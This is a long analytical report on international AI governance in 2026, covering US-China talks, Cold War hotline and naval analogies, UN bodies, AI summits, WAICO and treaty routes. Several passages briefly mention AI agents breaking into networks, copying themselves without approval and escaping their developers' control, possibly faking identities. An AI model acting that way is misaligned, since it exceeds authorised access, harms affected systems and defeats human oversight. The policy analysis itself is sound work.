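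Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its export controls. The new rules aimed to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips by renting them in data centres outside China, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. An American official would see no contradiction between the controls and the presidents' talks on reducing AI risks together, since the controls protect the lead that makes talking safe. Beijing probably sees them as an attempt to win the AI race while discussing its hazards.

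Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

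At the wider APEC meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bloomberg quoted the phrase as "robust regulation", which would also cover strict domestic rules. Trump added that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". Either wording rules out the sort of global standards body that Finland and Norway had proposed in September. It leaves room for a deal between two countries, which may be why Bessent could keep negotiating.

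The most concrete result of the summit emerged the next day, when Bessent told the American channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said both that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower, because a drone strike on a single truck is a military decision but hardly a major operation. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds would meet it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely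 on the machine's recommendations.

This understanding is much broader than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented. Both governments put the Lima statement in writing. According to VOA, the Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and the public knows of it from one American official. Rediff (2026) presents Bessent's account alongside Xinhua's, in which Xi speaks of human control in general and does not mention military decisions. An unwritten agreement can bind states in principle, but a court would need evidence that both meant to be bound. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or be monitored.

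It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the agenda through the trade consultations. No result was known by early December. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the governments could call that the promised exchange, but a conversation between leaders does not settle who staffs an incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

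Experts expect little more in the short term. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

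### What earlier hotlines and naval rules led to

People often compare the incident channel with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, while ships and missile crews were on alert. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It used teleprinters because written messages are easier to translate and harder to misunderstand than speech.

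The memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and each side's duty to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it never defined the emergencies the line was for. It did not need to, because the line connected heads of government, who could judge for themselves. This suggests that the AI channel could do without a full definition of an incident if only presidents used it. Technical staff exchanging routine warnings would need a definition to know when they must call.

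The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, American aircraft took off towards it from a carrier. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Moscow could otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention. An AI agent loose in a Chinese network would call for the same kind of message, but the recipient could not check it the way Soviet forces could check Johnson's, by watching the aircraft.

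It is much less clear that the hotline led to limits on weapons. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within seven weeks of the memorandum, but negotiators had been working on it for years, and fear from the missile crisis probably explains both agreements. The Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than two decades.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is in some ways a better model for AI, because it regulated behaviour as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the agreement, ships shadowing the other side had to stay far enough away to avoid collisions, and crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity.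 The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and dangerous encounters became less common.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over rights of passage that the agreement had not tried to settle. The agreement dates from the same week as the first Soviet-American limits on strategic weapons, but as with the hotline, better relations at the time are a more likely cause of the limits than the naval rules. The hotline and naval agreements were both binding, but neither restrained the arms race, because neither required the two countries to do so.

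An AI agreement modelled on those for naval incidents might forbid either state to let autonomous agents probe the other's hospitals or power grids, and require specialists to review suspected breaches each year. Breaches would be harder to prove than at sea, where the crews of two destroyers can photograph each other's ships. An agent may route its attack through a third country, and the state that runs it may not know about the attack.

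The United States and China signed a military maritime consultation agreement in 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China broke off the meetings, and they did not resume until April 2024. Officials have since met twice a year, most recently in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Soviet and American officers kept talking through worse crises than Pelosi's visit, partly because both navies thought the meetings useful in their own right. China has been readier to treat contact as a favour it can withdraw. If it took the same view of the incident channel, it could stop using it in a crisis over Taiwan, when a stray AI agent would be easiest to mistake for an attack.

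### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials from the two countries also meet in track-two talks, where they don't speak for their governments. They can discuss a proposal before any minister has to defend it, and keep meeting when official contact stops.

One such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought researchers to Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva meeting. The participants, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, signed a joint statement on red lines for AI. They proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The statement is not binding, and neither the United States nor China has adopted it. But officials drafting rules for the incident channel could require a warning when an agent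 copies itself without approval, which is a far more precise trigger than a "serious incident".

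## What the United Nations and other international bodies do about AI risks

About 190 governments are not part of the talks between the United States and China, although an AI accident in either country could affect them. They deal with AI risks through the United Nations, a series of summits, groups of mostly rich countries and, since July 2026, a new organisation in Shanghai. These bodies produce reports, declarations, tests and technical standards, but none of them can order an AI company to do anything.

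### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's present work on AI began with the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact also covers internet access, data and online safety. In its section on AI, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, and they asked standards bodies to work towards compatible rules. The Compact is soft law because the Assembly can only make recommendations, except on matters such as the UN's own budget.

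Diplomats took another eleven months to agree on what the two new bodies would do, and the Assembly set their terms in Resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from the same country. They assess existing research on non-military AI and publish an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society once a year, and its chairs then write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so no state has to accept it.

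The United States opposed the panel despite these modest terms. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other 74 members abstained or did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, so its objection reflects a change of president more than a settled American view of the UN.

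The objection is weak as a description of the panel, which has no authority over any government or company, but it is more plausible as a forecast. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. An administration that wants no AI treaty therefore has some reason to oppose a scientific body that might lead to one. But opposing the panel reduces that administration's influence over a report that other governments will read.

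The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026. In the summary, it describes AI's potential benefits as enormous if people introduce it thoughtfully, and commits to weighing the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The panel warns that policymakers may get their evidence too late, a problem that also affects its own work because it can only assess available research. For example, the Australian government still didn't know in July about the June break-in at the country's health data portal, so the panel could hardly have considered it. Yearly reviews will probably keep missing such incidents until labs are required to disclose them.

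The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Secretary-General had invited heads of state and government, according to ITU's *Глобальный диалог по вопросам управления ИИ в Palexpo, Женева, Швейцария* (2026). Giulio Coppi of the campaign group Access Now credited the dialogue with raising the alarm about humanitarian risks, but complained that the AI for Good summit held the same week mostly listened to industry. Neither event moved governments much closer to a treaty. The dialogue has no draft treaty to negotiate, and its participants have no mandate to write one. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, told Stokel-Walker that it would be difficult to get a treaty before the next dialogue in 2027.

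The UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission at the summit to widen access to AI and build trust in it. The commission includes heads of state but neither the American nor the Chinese government. The UN modelled it on a commission that has promoted broadband since 2010, though a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

More of the practical work happens in the ITU's standards groups. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of its standardisation bureau, argues that standards are the easiest place for governments to start cooperating on AI. One new group, backed by Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments, will study how to verify the identity of AI agents. If agents carried an identity that others could check, a hospital that found an agent in its network could trace it to the company running it. Companies have a commercial reason to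 follow such standards, because customers and regulators in many countries recognise them. But the standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and an agent that had escaped its developer's control might fake its identity or carry none.

### Calls for an institution and a framework

Norway and Finland have proposed something more ambitious than a yearly meeting. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatures on 21 September, from leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why some reports counted 21 countries. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, France, Britain, Japan or India.

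In the call, the leaders made separate requests of companies, governments and UN members. They asked companies to write safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. The testing would be mandatory only if governments passed laws, but the leaders did not explicitly promise any. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation.

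The request to UN members, which has attracted the most attention, asks them to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Swiss site cash.ch described these standards as binding, but the call does not use that word. "Enable verification" could mean giving inspectors a right to enter data centres, or setting up a laboratory that publishes test methods for others to use.

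The General Assembly could vote to open talks on such an institution, and because no state has a veto there, the talks could start without the United States or China. But the institution could not inspect labs in countries that had not joined, and it might learn from a company's launch announcement that a model had crossed a threshold. The text is probably best read as an attempt to put the idea on the UN's agenda and leave the hard questions for later.

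Two months later, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed it by calling on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. He did not propose a treaty, though the framework's name could be confused with a framework convention, which is a type of treaty.

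His opening speech gives some idea of what the framework might contain. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that he wanted common terminology, assessments that countries could compare, shared lessons from serious incidents and credible independent oversight. He did not assume that every country would regulate in the same way. Officials could do everything except the oversight by exchanging documents. Oversight is harder because somebody would have to decide who may inspect a lab and what happens if the lab refuses.

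Guterres also said that a UN-supported network for training and expertise now had 27 centres in five regions, and he has proposed a fund to pay for more of this work. The fund would address the suspicion among poorer countries that "safety" is a way to keep them out. But it would need donors, and the United States, the richest potential donor, voted against the scientific panel, which is much cheaper.

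The timing of the Bridgetown proposal was poor. Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit four days before the Bridgetown summit opened, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to decide whether to pursue a proposal that the United States, the leading AI power, is likely to oppose. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Her view is reasonable, but the proposed framework would not itself create laws. Guterres also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, which diplomats are discussing in separate UN talks.

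### The summits from Bletchley Park to Delhi

Leaders have also met at AI summits that no permanent organisation runs. Because each host chooses the subject, drafts the declaration and invites the guests, the summits have been quick to arrange, and the subject can change from one summit to the next.

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on the risks of frontier AI. In a declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, but they did not agree to restrict any model. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

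Companies made the most exact promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu, pledged to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Taken literally, this is a stricter limit than any that governments have accepted for frontier AI. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them.

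France changed the emphasis from safety to investment and access when it hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Both endorsed the declaration from the Delhi summit a year later, as had 88 countries and international organisations in total by 21 February 2026. That declaration dealt largely with sharing the benefits of AI and described its measures as voluntary. The United States could endorse it because it did not create global governance of AI, which the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his country rejected.

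Endorsements tripled between the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk declined. The summits got American and Chinese officials to endorse the same description of frontier risks, which the UN has not done since. But the summits have no staff to check whether anyone kept a promise, and a government that dislikes one host's agenda can wait for the next host. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in 2027.

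In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Security. According to dpa-AFX, he said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He also argued that companies should have to agree to its principles to sell in the signatories' markets. This condition would make the pledge much stronger, but Macron could not impose it alone. Rules for selling AI products in France come largely from the EU, and if the EU adopted the condition, the binding rule would be European law.

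France has tried this format before. In 2018 Macron launched the Paris Call on security in cyberspace. The United States joined only in 2021, after a change of president, and China and Russia never joined. The new call may gain signatories in the same way.

### The OECD, the G7 and the safety institutes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. The principles are soft law and, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD now houses the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 with 15 members and by mid-2026 included 46 countries and the EU. The United States is a member of the partnership, but China is not.

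The OECD's most useful products may be its definitions. Lawmakers drafting the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both drew on its definition of an AI system. In 2024 it also published a definition of a serious AI incident, which covers deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The United States and China could reasonably start from this text when they define incidents for their own channel. China might not like borrowing from an organisation it does not belong to, but as a member of the G20 it endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019.

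The G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in 2023. The code asks developers to test their models, have outsiders test them and publish what the models can and cannot do. In 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system for the code, and about twenty organisations filed reports in the first round. The reports make it easier to compare what companies say about their safety work, but reporting is voluntary and the OECD does not inspect the labs to verify the answers.

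Government scientists test AI models through the network of national AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. The institutes have run joint tests in which several teams examine the same model in different languages and then compare their methods. The work is slow because a translation or a change in a model's settings can alter the result. It also lays the groundwork for the common tests that a capability threshold needs.

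The network has no treaty and no power to demand access to a model. The institutes in Britain and the United States have relied largely on labs to give them access voluntarily. Their position has also shifted with politics. The Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name in 2025, and later that year the network dropped it too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the technical work, but it is a sign that the members have not agreed on what to do if a test goes badly. China's counterpart body is outside the network.

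### WAICO

China has put its effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

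The agreement is a treaty, and signing it was only the first step. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also describes it as a treaty. On 6 November, the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification, the first such approval by any member. Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster, reported that the Russian government accepted the agreement in mid-November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the treaty's official custodian. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

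It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it. If Klerk.ru confused the two, the agreement may still need more ratifications before the organisation can be established.

A treaty can create an AI organisation without regulating AI. WAICO's founding text was not yet public when Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), an article on a Hungarian university's blog, appeared two days after the signing. Russia's foreign ministry has since published the text, according to Klerk.ru. Xinhua reports that it covers the organisation's aims, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership rules. Apart from the principles, these are the ordinary parts of an institutional charter. Xinhua adds that joining will not bring "unnecessary"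 constraints on a country's AI development.

According to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru, the agreement does not oblige members to hand over source code or secret work, or to use particular foreign software, and each country continues to apply its own laws. According to a summary that Kazakhstan's government posted for public comment before the signing, the organisation is limited to civilian AI. By all these accounts, the treaty commits its members to an organisation but does not limit the AI they build. A member that trained a dangerous model without testing it or telling anyone would not obviously be in breach.

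The members could adopt stricter rules later, but that depends on how the organisation takes decisions and whether those decisions bind a member that disagrees. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions a decision-making procedure without describing it. The plans announced so far focus on other work. The first priority is helping developing countries to use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is matching countries that want AI products with those that supply them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in the former Soviet region, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI.

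For many members this is a good reason to join. A government in Lesotho or Laos may have more to gain from trained engineers and cheap models than from a limit on training runs that nobody in the country could carry out. China gains influence, customers for its technology and a forum that the United States does not attend. Ludovika's article compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank, which China helped to create when Western governments would not give up their leading positions in the older lenders. The comparison is imperfect because no Western-led body was already doing WAICO's job.

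The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. No EU member had signed by July, nor had Japan, South Korea, Australia or India. Ludovika's article attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's membership, and Europe's to a different approach to regulation, although it is hard to be sure of either motive.

### Members and legal force

The table gives each count with its date because several lists are still open. "None" means the output creates no legal duty under international law.

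| Channel | Who takes part | What it produces | Legal force | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts, approved February 2026 | Yearly report | None | Experts from both; US government voted against |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN members, companies and civil society | Chairs' summary | None | Open to both |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 September 2026 | Request for an institution | None | Neither |
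| Bridgetown summit | Hosted by the UN and Barbados, November 2026 | Call for talks on a risk framework | None | Addressed to both |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023; 88 countries and organisations, February 2026 | Declarations and company pledges | None | Both at Bletchley Park and Delhi; only China signed in Paris |
| Paris Call | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, November 2026 | Shared principles | None | Unclear |
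| OECD and the Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU, mid-2026 | Principles, definitions and company reports | None | United States only |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Code of conduct for developers | None | United States only |
| Safety institute network | Nine countries and the EU, November 2024 | Joint tests | None | United States only |
| WAICO | 38 signatories, 9 November 2026 | Training, technical cooperation and standards | Treaty, with no reported limits on AI | China only |

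### Whether these bodies compete or divide the work

Ten channels may be too many, because a ministry with two people working on AI cannot follow them all, while a large company or a great power can send someone to each. Governments can also take a proposal to whichever forum is most likely to weaken it. The United States opposed the UN's panel and then obtained the text it wanted, the Carolina Principles, from the G20.

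Some of the overlap is hard to justify. The UN's panel and the report that came out of the Bletchley Park summit both review the science of AI risks for governments. Bengio chairs the report and sits on the panel, which should at least prevent accidental contradictions between them. France did not sign the call that Norway and Finland published, and two months after its publication Macron was promoting a separate one. Leaders worried about much the same risks are now collecting signatures for two different calls.

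The case for having many bodies is that each can do something the others cannot. The safety institutes have the technical staff that a UN conference lacks, but a group of ten institutes does not have the UN's legitimacy. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026), a University of Cambridge paper, recommends cooperation domain by domain, which does not require governments to agree on everything first. Having several bodies also gives some protection against a veto. American opposition did not stop the UN's panel, and American scientists can work with other institutes even while their government rejects global governance.

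WAICO's members have said that they want to divide the work too. Russia's foreign ministry says the organisation should treat the UN as the central forum and support negotiations there, according to Rambler, a Russian news portal. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, reports that Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. His remark was polite but fell well short of asking countries to join. Promises to respect the UN are also easy to make before the two bodies have disagreed about anything.

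The supposedly rival blocs share some members. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa all signed both the Norwegian-Finnish call and the WAICO agreement, whose founders are listed by 360.ru, a Russian news site. Kenya has also belonged to the institute network from the start. It could bring the network's test methods to WAICO in Shanghai, and it has little reason to treat the two organisations as enemies.

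Duplicated training courses waste some money but do little harm, while competing technical standards could do real damage. The ITU, the safety institutes and WAICO all have plans or projects on standards or testing. Suppose WAICO's members adopted one test for whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and the institutes adopted another. A company whose model failed the institutes' test could show its customers a certificate for passing WAICO's. Governments might then argue for years over which test to write into an agreement. Kaspersen complains that in the current system "the fragments exist, but the middleware doesn't". By "middleware" she means the layer that would let systems from different countries work together.

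No such rivalry exists yet over limits on frontier AI, because no international body is responsible for them. The UN's panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, the institutes cannot demand access, and WAICO's founders promised to avoid unnecessary constraints. Merging all ten would not create a body with the power to inspect. A more useful next step would be for American and Chinese scientists to jointly test one model from each country. This would need no new organisation, and it would fit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects from the talks with Beijing.

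## How voluntary commitments become binding law

International law has no standard procedure for turning a pledge into a legal duty. Governments have used several routes, which differ in who has to agree and how long they take.

| Route | Starting point | Binding result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, then a treaty after a shock | Nuclear accident guidelines, 1984–85 | Notification convention in force, October 1986 |
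| Voluntary procedure made compulsory | Consent procedure for chemical imports, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention in force, February 2004 |
| UN declaration, then a treaty | Principles for outer space, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty in force, October 1967 |
| Framework convention, then protocols | Vienna ozone convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 |
| Security Council decision | No earlier text needed | Resolution 1540, April 2004 |
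| Custom | Stockholm Declaration, 1972 | World Court recognised the duty in 1996 and applied it to climate in July 2025 |
| Standards given legal effect | Voluntary food standard | World Trade Organization ruling, 2002 |

### A treaty after a disaster

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did little harm outside the plant, but it made governments ask how they would warn each other of a worse one. In 1984 experts and observers from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, drafted what became the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). An accident was reportable if radioactive material might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The experts relied on the emergency plan that each plant should already have, rather than trying to list every kind of accident.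 If the plan required the operator to alert outside authorities, and the emergency zone reached across a border, the neighbouring government should be told at once. States should also name contacts who could answer at any hour, agree on a language and test the communication lines often.

The guidelines were not binding. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent for two days, until Swedish monitoring stations had detected the fallout. The IAEA's board then called for two treaties, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. States adopted them on 26 September, and the notification treaty entered into force a month later.

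The drafters could work this fast because much of the text already existed. The treaty's test for a reportable accident is almost the same as the one in the guidelines. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and it left out the harder question of how safe reactors had to be, which no treaty in force covered until 1996. Some governments were unhappy with the result. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported fears that loopholes could excuse delay and secrecy, and complaints that each country could decide whether to disclose accidents with nuclear weapons. The treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

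The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 alarmed governments without causing mass harm, which makes them closer to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl. Baker expects that an AI crisis with global impact could quickly persuade states to accept binding rules, and that they would then need guidance on what to write. The useful work before such a crisis is therefore to draft the guidelines. A reporting rule tied to each lab's own emergency plan would spare the United States and China from defining every possible incident. When a lab activated its plan to stop an agent, it would tell its government, which would tell any country whose systems the agent had reached. A lab could avoid this duty by writing a lax plan, so national regulators would have to approve the plans. A disaster may not lead to cooperation at all if the victims believe it was an attack.

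### A voluntary procedure made compulsory

In the 1980s, companies exported pesticides that were illegal at home to countries with few means of assessing them. The UN's food and environment agencies responded in 1989 with a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. When a government banned a chemical on health or environmental grounds, the agencies sent the evidence to other governments. Each importing country then stated whether it would accept the chemical, and exporting countries were supposed to make their companies respect that decision.

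Governments had run this procedure for about seven years when they began negotiating a treaty in 1996. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998 and kept the procedure voluntary until the fiftieth ratification brought the treaty into force in 2004. By then ministries had the staff and exporters knew the forms, so the new legal duty changed their daily work very little. The treaty's weak point is that adding a chemical to its list requires consensus. Since 2006 a few states, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer.

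The closest equivalent in AI is the testing that the British and American institutes do, with the labs' permission, before a model's release. Under a consent procedure, if a lab wanted to offer a model above a capability threshold abroad, its government would first send the test results to the importing governments. Each could accept the model, refuse it or set conditions. That would give Kenya, for example, some say over a model from California. The procedure would suit models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can block users country by country. It would do little about a model that anyone can download, and nothing about one that a lab keeps for its own research.

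### A declaration followed by a treaty

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for outer space. Under the declaration, no state could claim the Moon, and states would be responsible for everything their nationals did in space. The Soviet Union had wanted to keep private companies out of space, while the United States wanted to let them in. They compromised by allowing companies to operate there under the "authorization and continuing supervision" of their own state. In June 1966 each superpower submitted a draft treaty, and within six months they agreed on a text that repeated most of the declaration. The treaty entered into force in October 1967.

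The declaration helped because it was already written as a set of duties, which lawyers could copy into a treaty. The timing also helped, because neither country had reached the Moon. A ban on claiming it required neither to give anything up yet, and each had reason to fear that the other would get there first.

An Assembly declaration on AI could borrow the rule on companies almost unchanged, requiring every state to authorise and supervise the frontier labs on its territory. It could also include the principle from the Lima statement that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote, but they mostly encourage states to act and would give treaty drafters little to copy. The larger obstacle is that AI companies are already making money and Trump believes the United States is ahead. Washington would be giving up something it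 thinks it has, which was not true of the Moon in 1963.

### A framework convention followed by protocols

In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It required them to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange data, but it did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999.

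The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has three features that an AI treaty could copy. First, it could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so it could not start without the major consumers. An AI treaty that needed ratification by the hosts of two-thirds of frontier compute would almost certainly need the United States, which would give that country a veto over the treaty's start. Second, the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with states that stayed outside. Third, the parties could tighten existing limits by a weighted two-thirds vote that bound everyone, including those that voted against it. A similar procedure would let an AI treaty update a capability threshold for all members at once.

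Ozone is an unusually good case because companies could develop substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals and a small number of producers dominated the market. The record elsewhere is worse, as Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. The climate framework convention entered into force in 1994, but its Kyoto Protocol followed only in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The biodiversity convention's first two protocols entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the convention did.

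Villalobos and Maas still favour a framework convention for AI. They think separate treaties would split the world between an American-led group concerned with model safety and a Chinese-led group concerned with sharing the benefits. WAICO, created after they wrote, partly supports this view. A framework could cover both subjects in general terms and leave the details to protocols. It would also suit AI because the technology's effects are hard to predict, and a detailed treaty written too early could lock in the wrong rules for decades.

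Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that under a framework treaty, governments can treat vague duties as the most they have to do, or join the main treaty and refuse the protocols. They also cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states usually choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate as well. Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid. The main treaty would contain detailed duties wherever states already agree, along with at least a basic verification system. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets or to the benefits of AI depend on compliance.

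The list with deadlines is the most practical part of this, though a duty to negotiate would not oblige states to agree. The claim that states already agree on enough is much weaker. Villalobos and Maas rely partly on the General Assembly's support for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for that phrase without accepting a ban on anything. They suggest banning highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning as one red line. Companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own, so states would find that ban much harder to agree on today. Incident reporting is a better candidate for the detailed half of a hybrid treaty, because it would not require anyone to withdraw a product.

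### A decision by the Security Council

Security Council Resolution 1540 had no voluntary stage. In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted to running a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries. The Council's permanent members had already been discussing a draft on such trafficking, and on 28 April the Council adopted it unanimously. The resolution immediately required states to legislate. They also had to report on their laws to a new committee, which still exists but cannot punish a state that does nothing. India and others objected that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world.

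The five permanent members agreed because the resolution targeted traffickers and terrorists and did not restrict their own arsenals. A resolution on AI would need a similar target. It could require all states to outlaw the theft of frontier models by criminal groups, or the sale of agents built to attack hospitals. Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI misuse, since it requires laws against helping non-state actors make biological weapons, and those laws could apply to a company that knowingly let its model provide such help. But the Council is very unlikely to limit the training of frontier models, because the United States and China would be voting on restrictions on their own companies.

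### Custom and the duty of due diligence

The non-binding 1972 Stockholm Declaration stated that countries must make sure activities under their control do not damage the environment of other countries. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that this duty had become part of international law. In July 2025 the Court applied it to climate change in an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested at the urging of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state.

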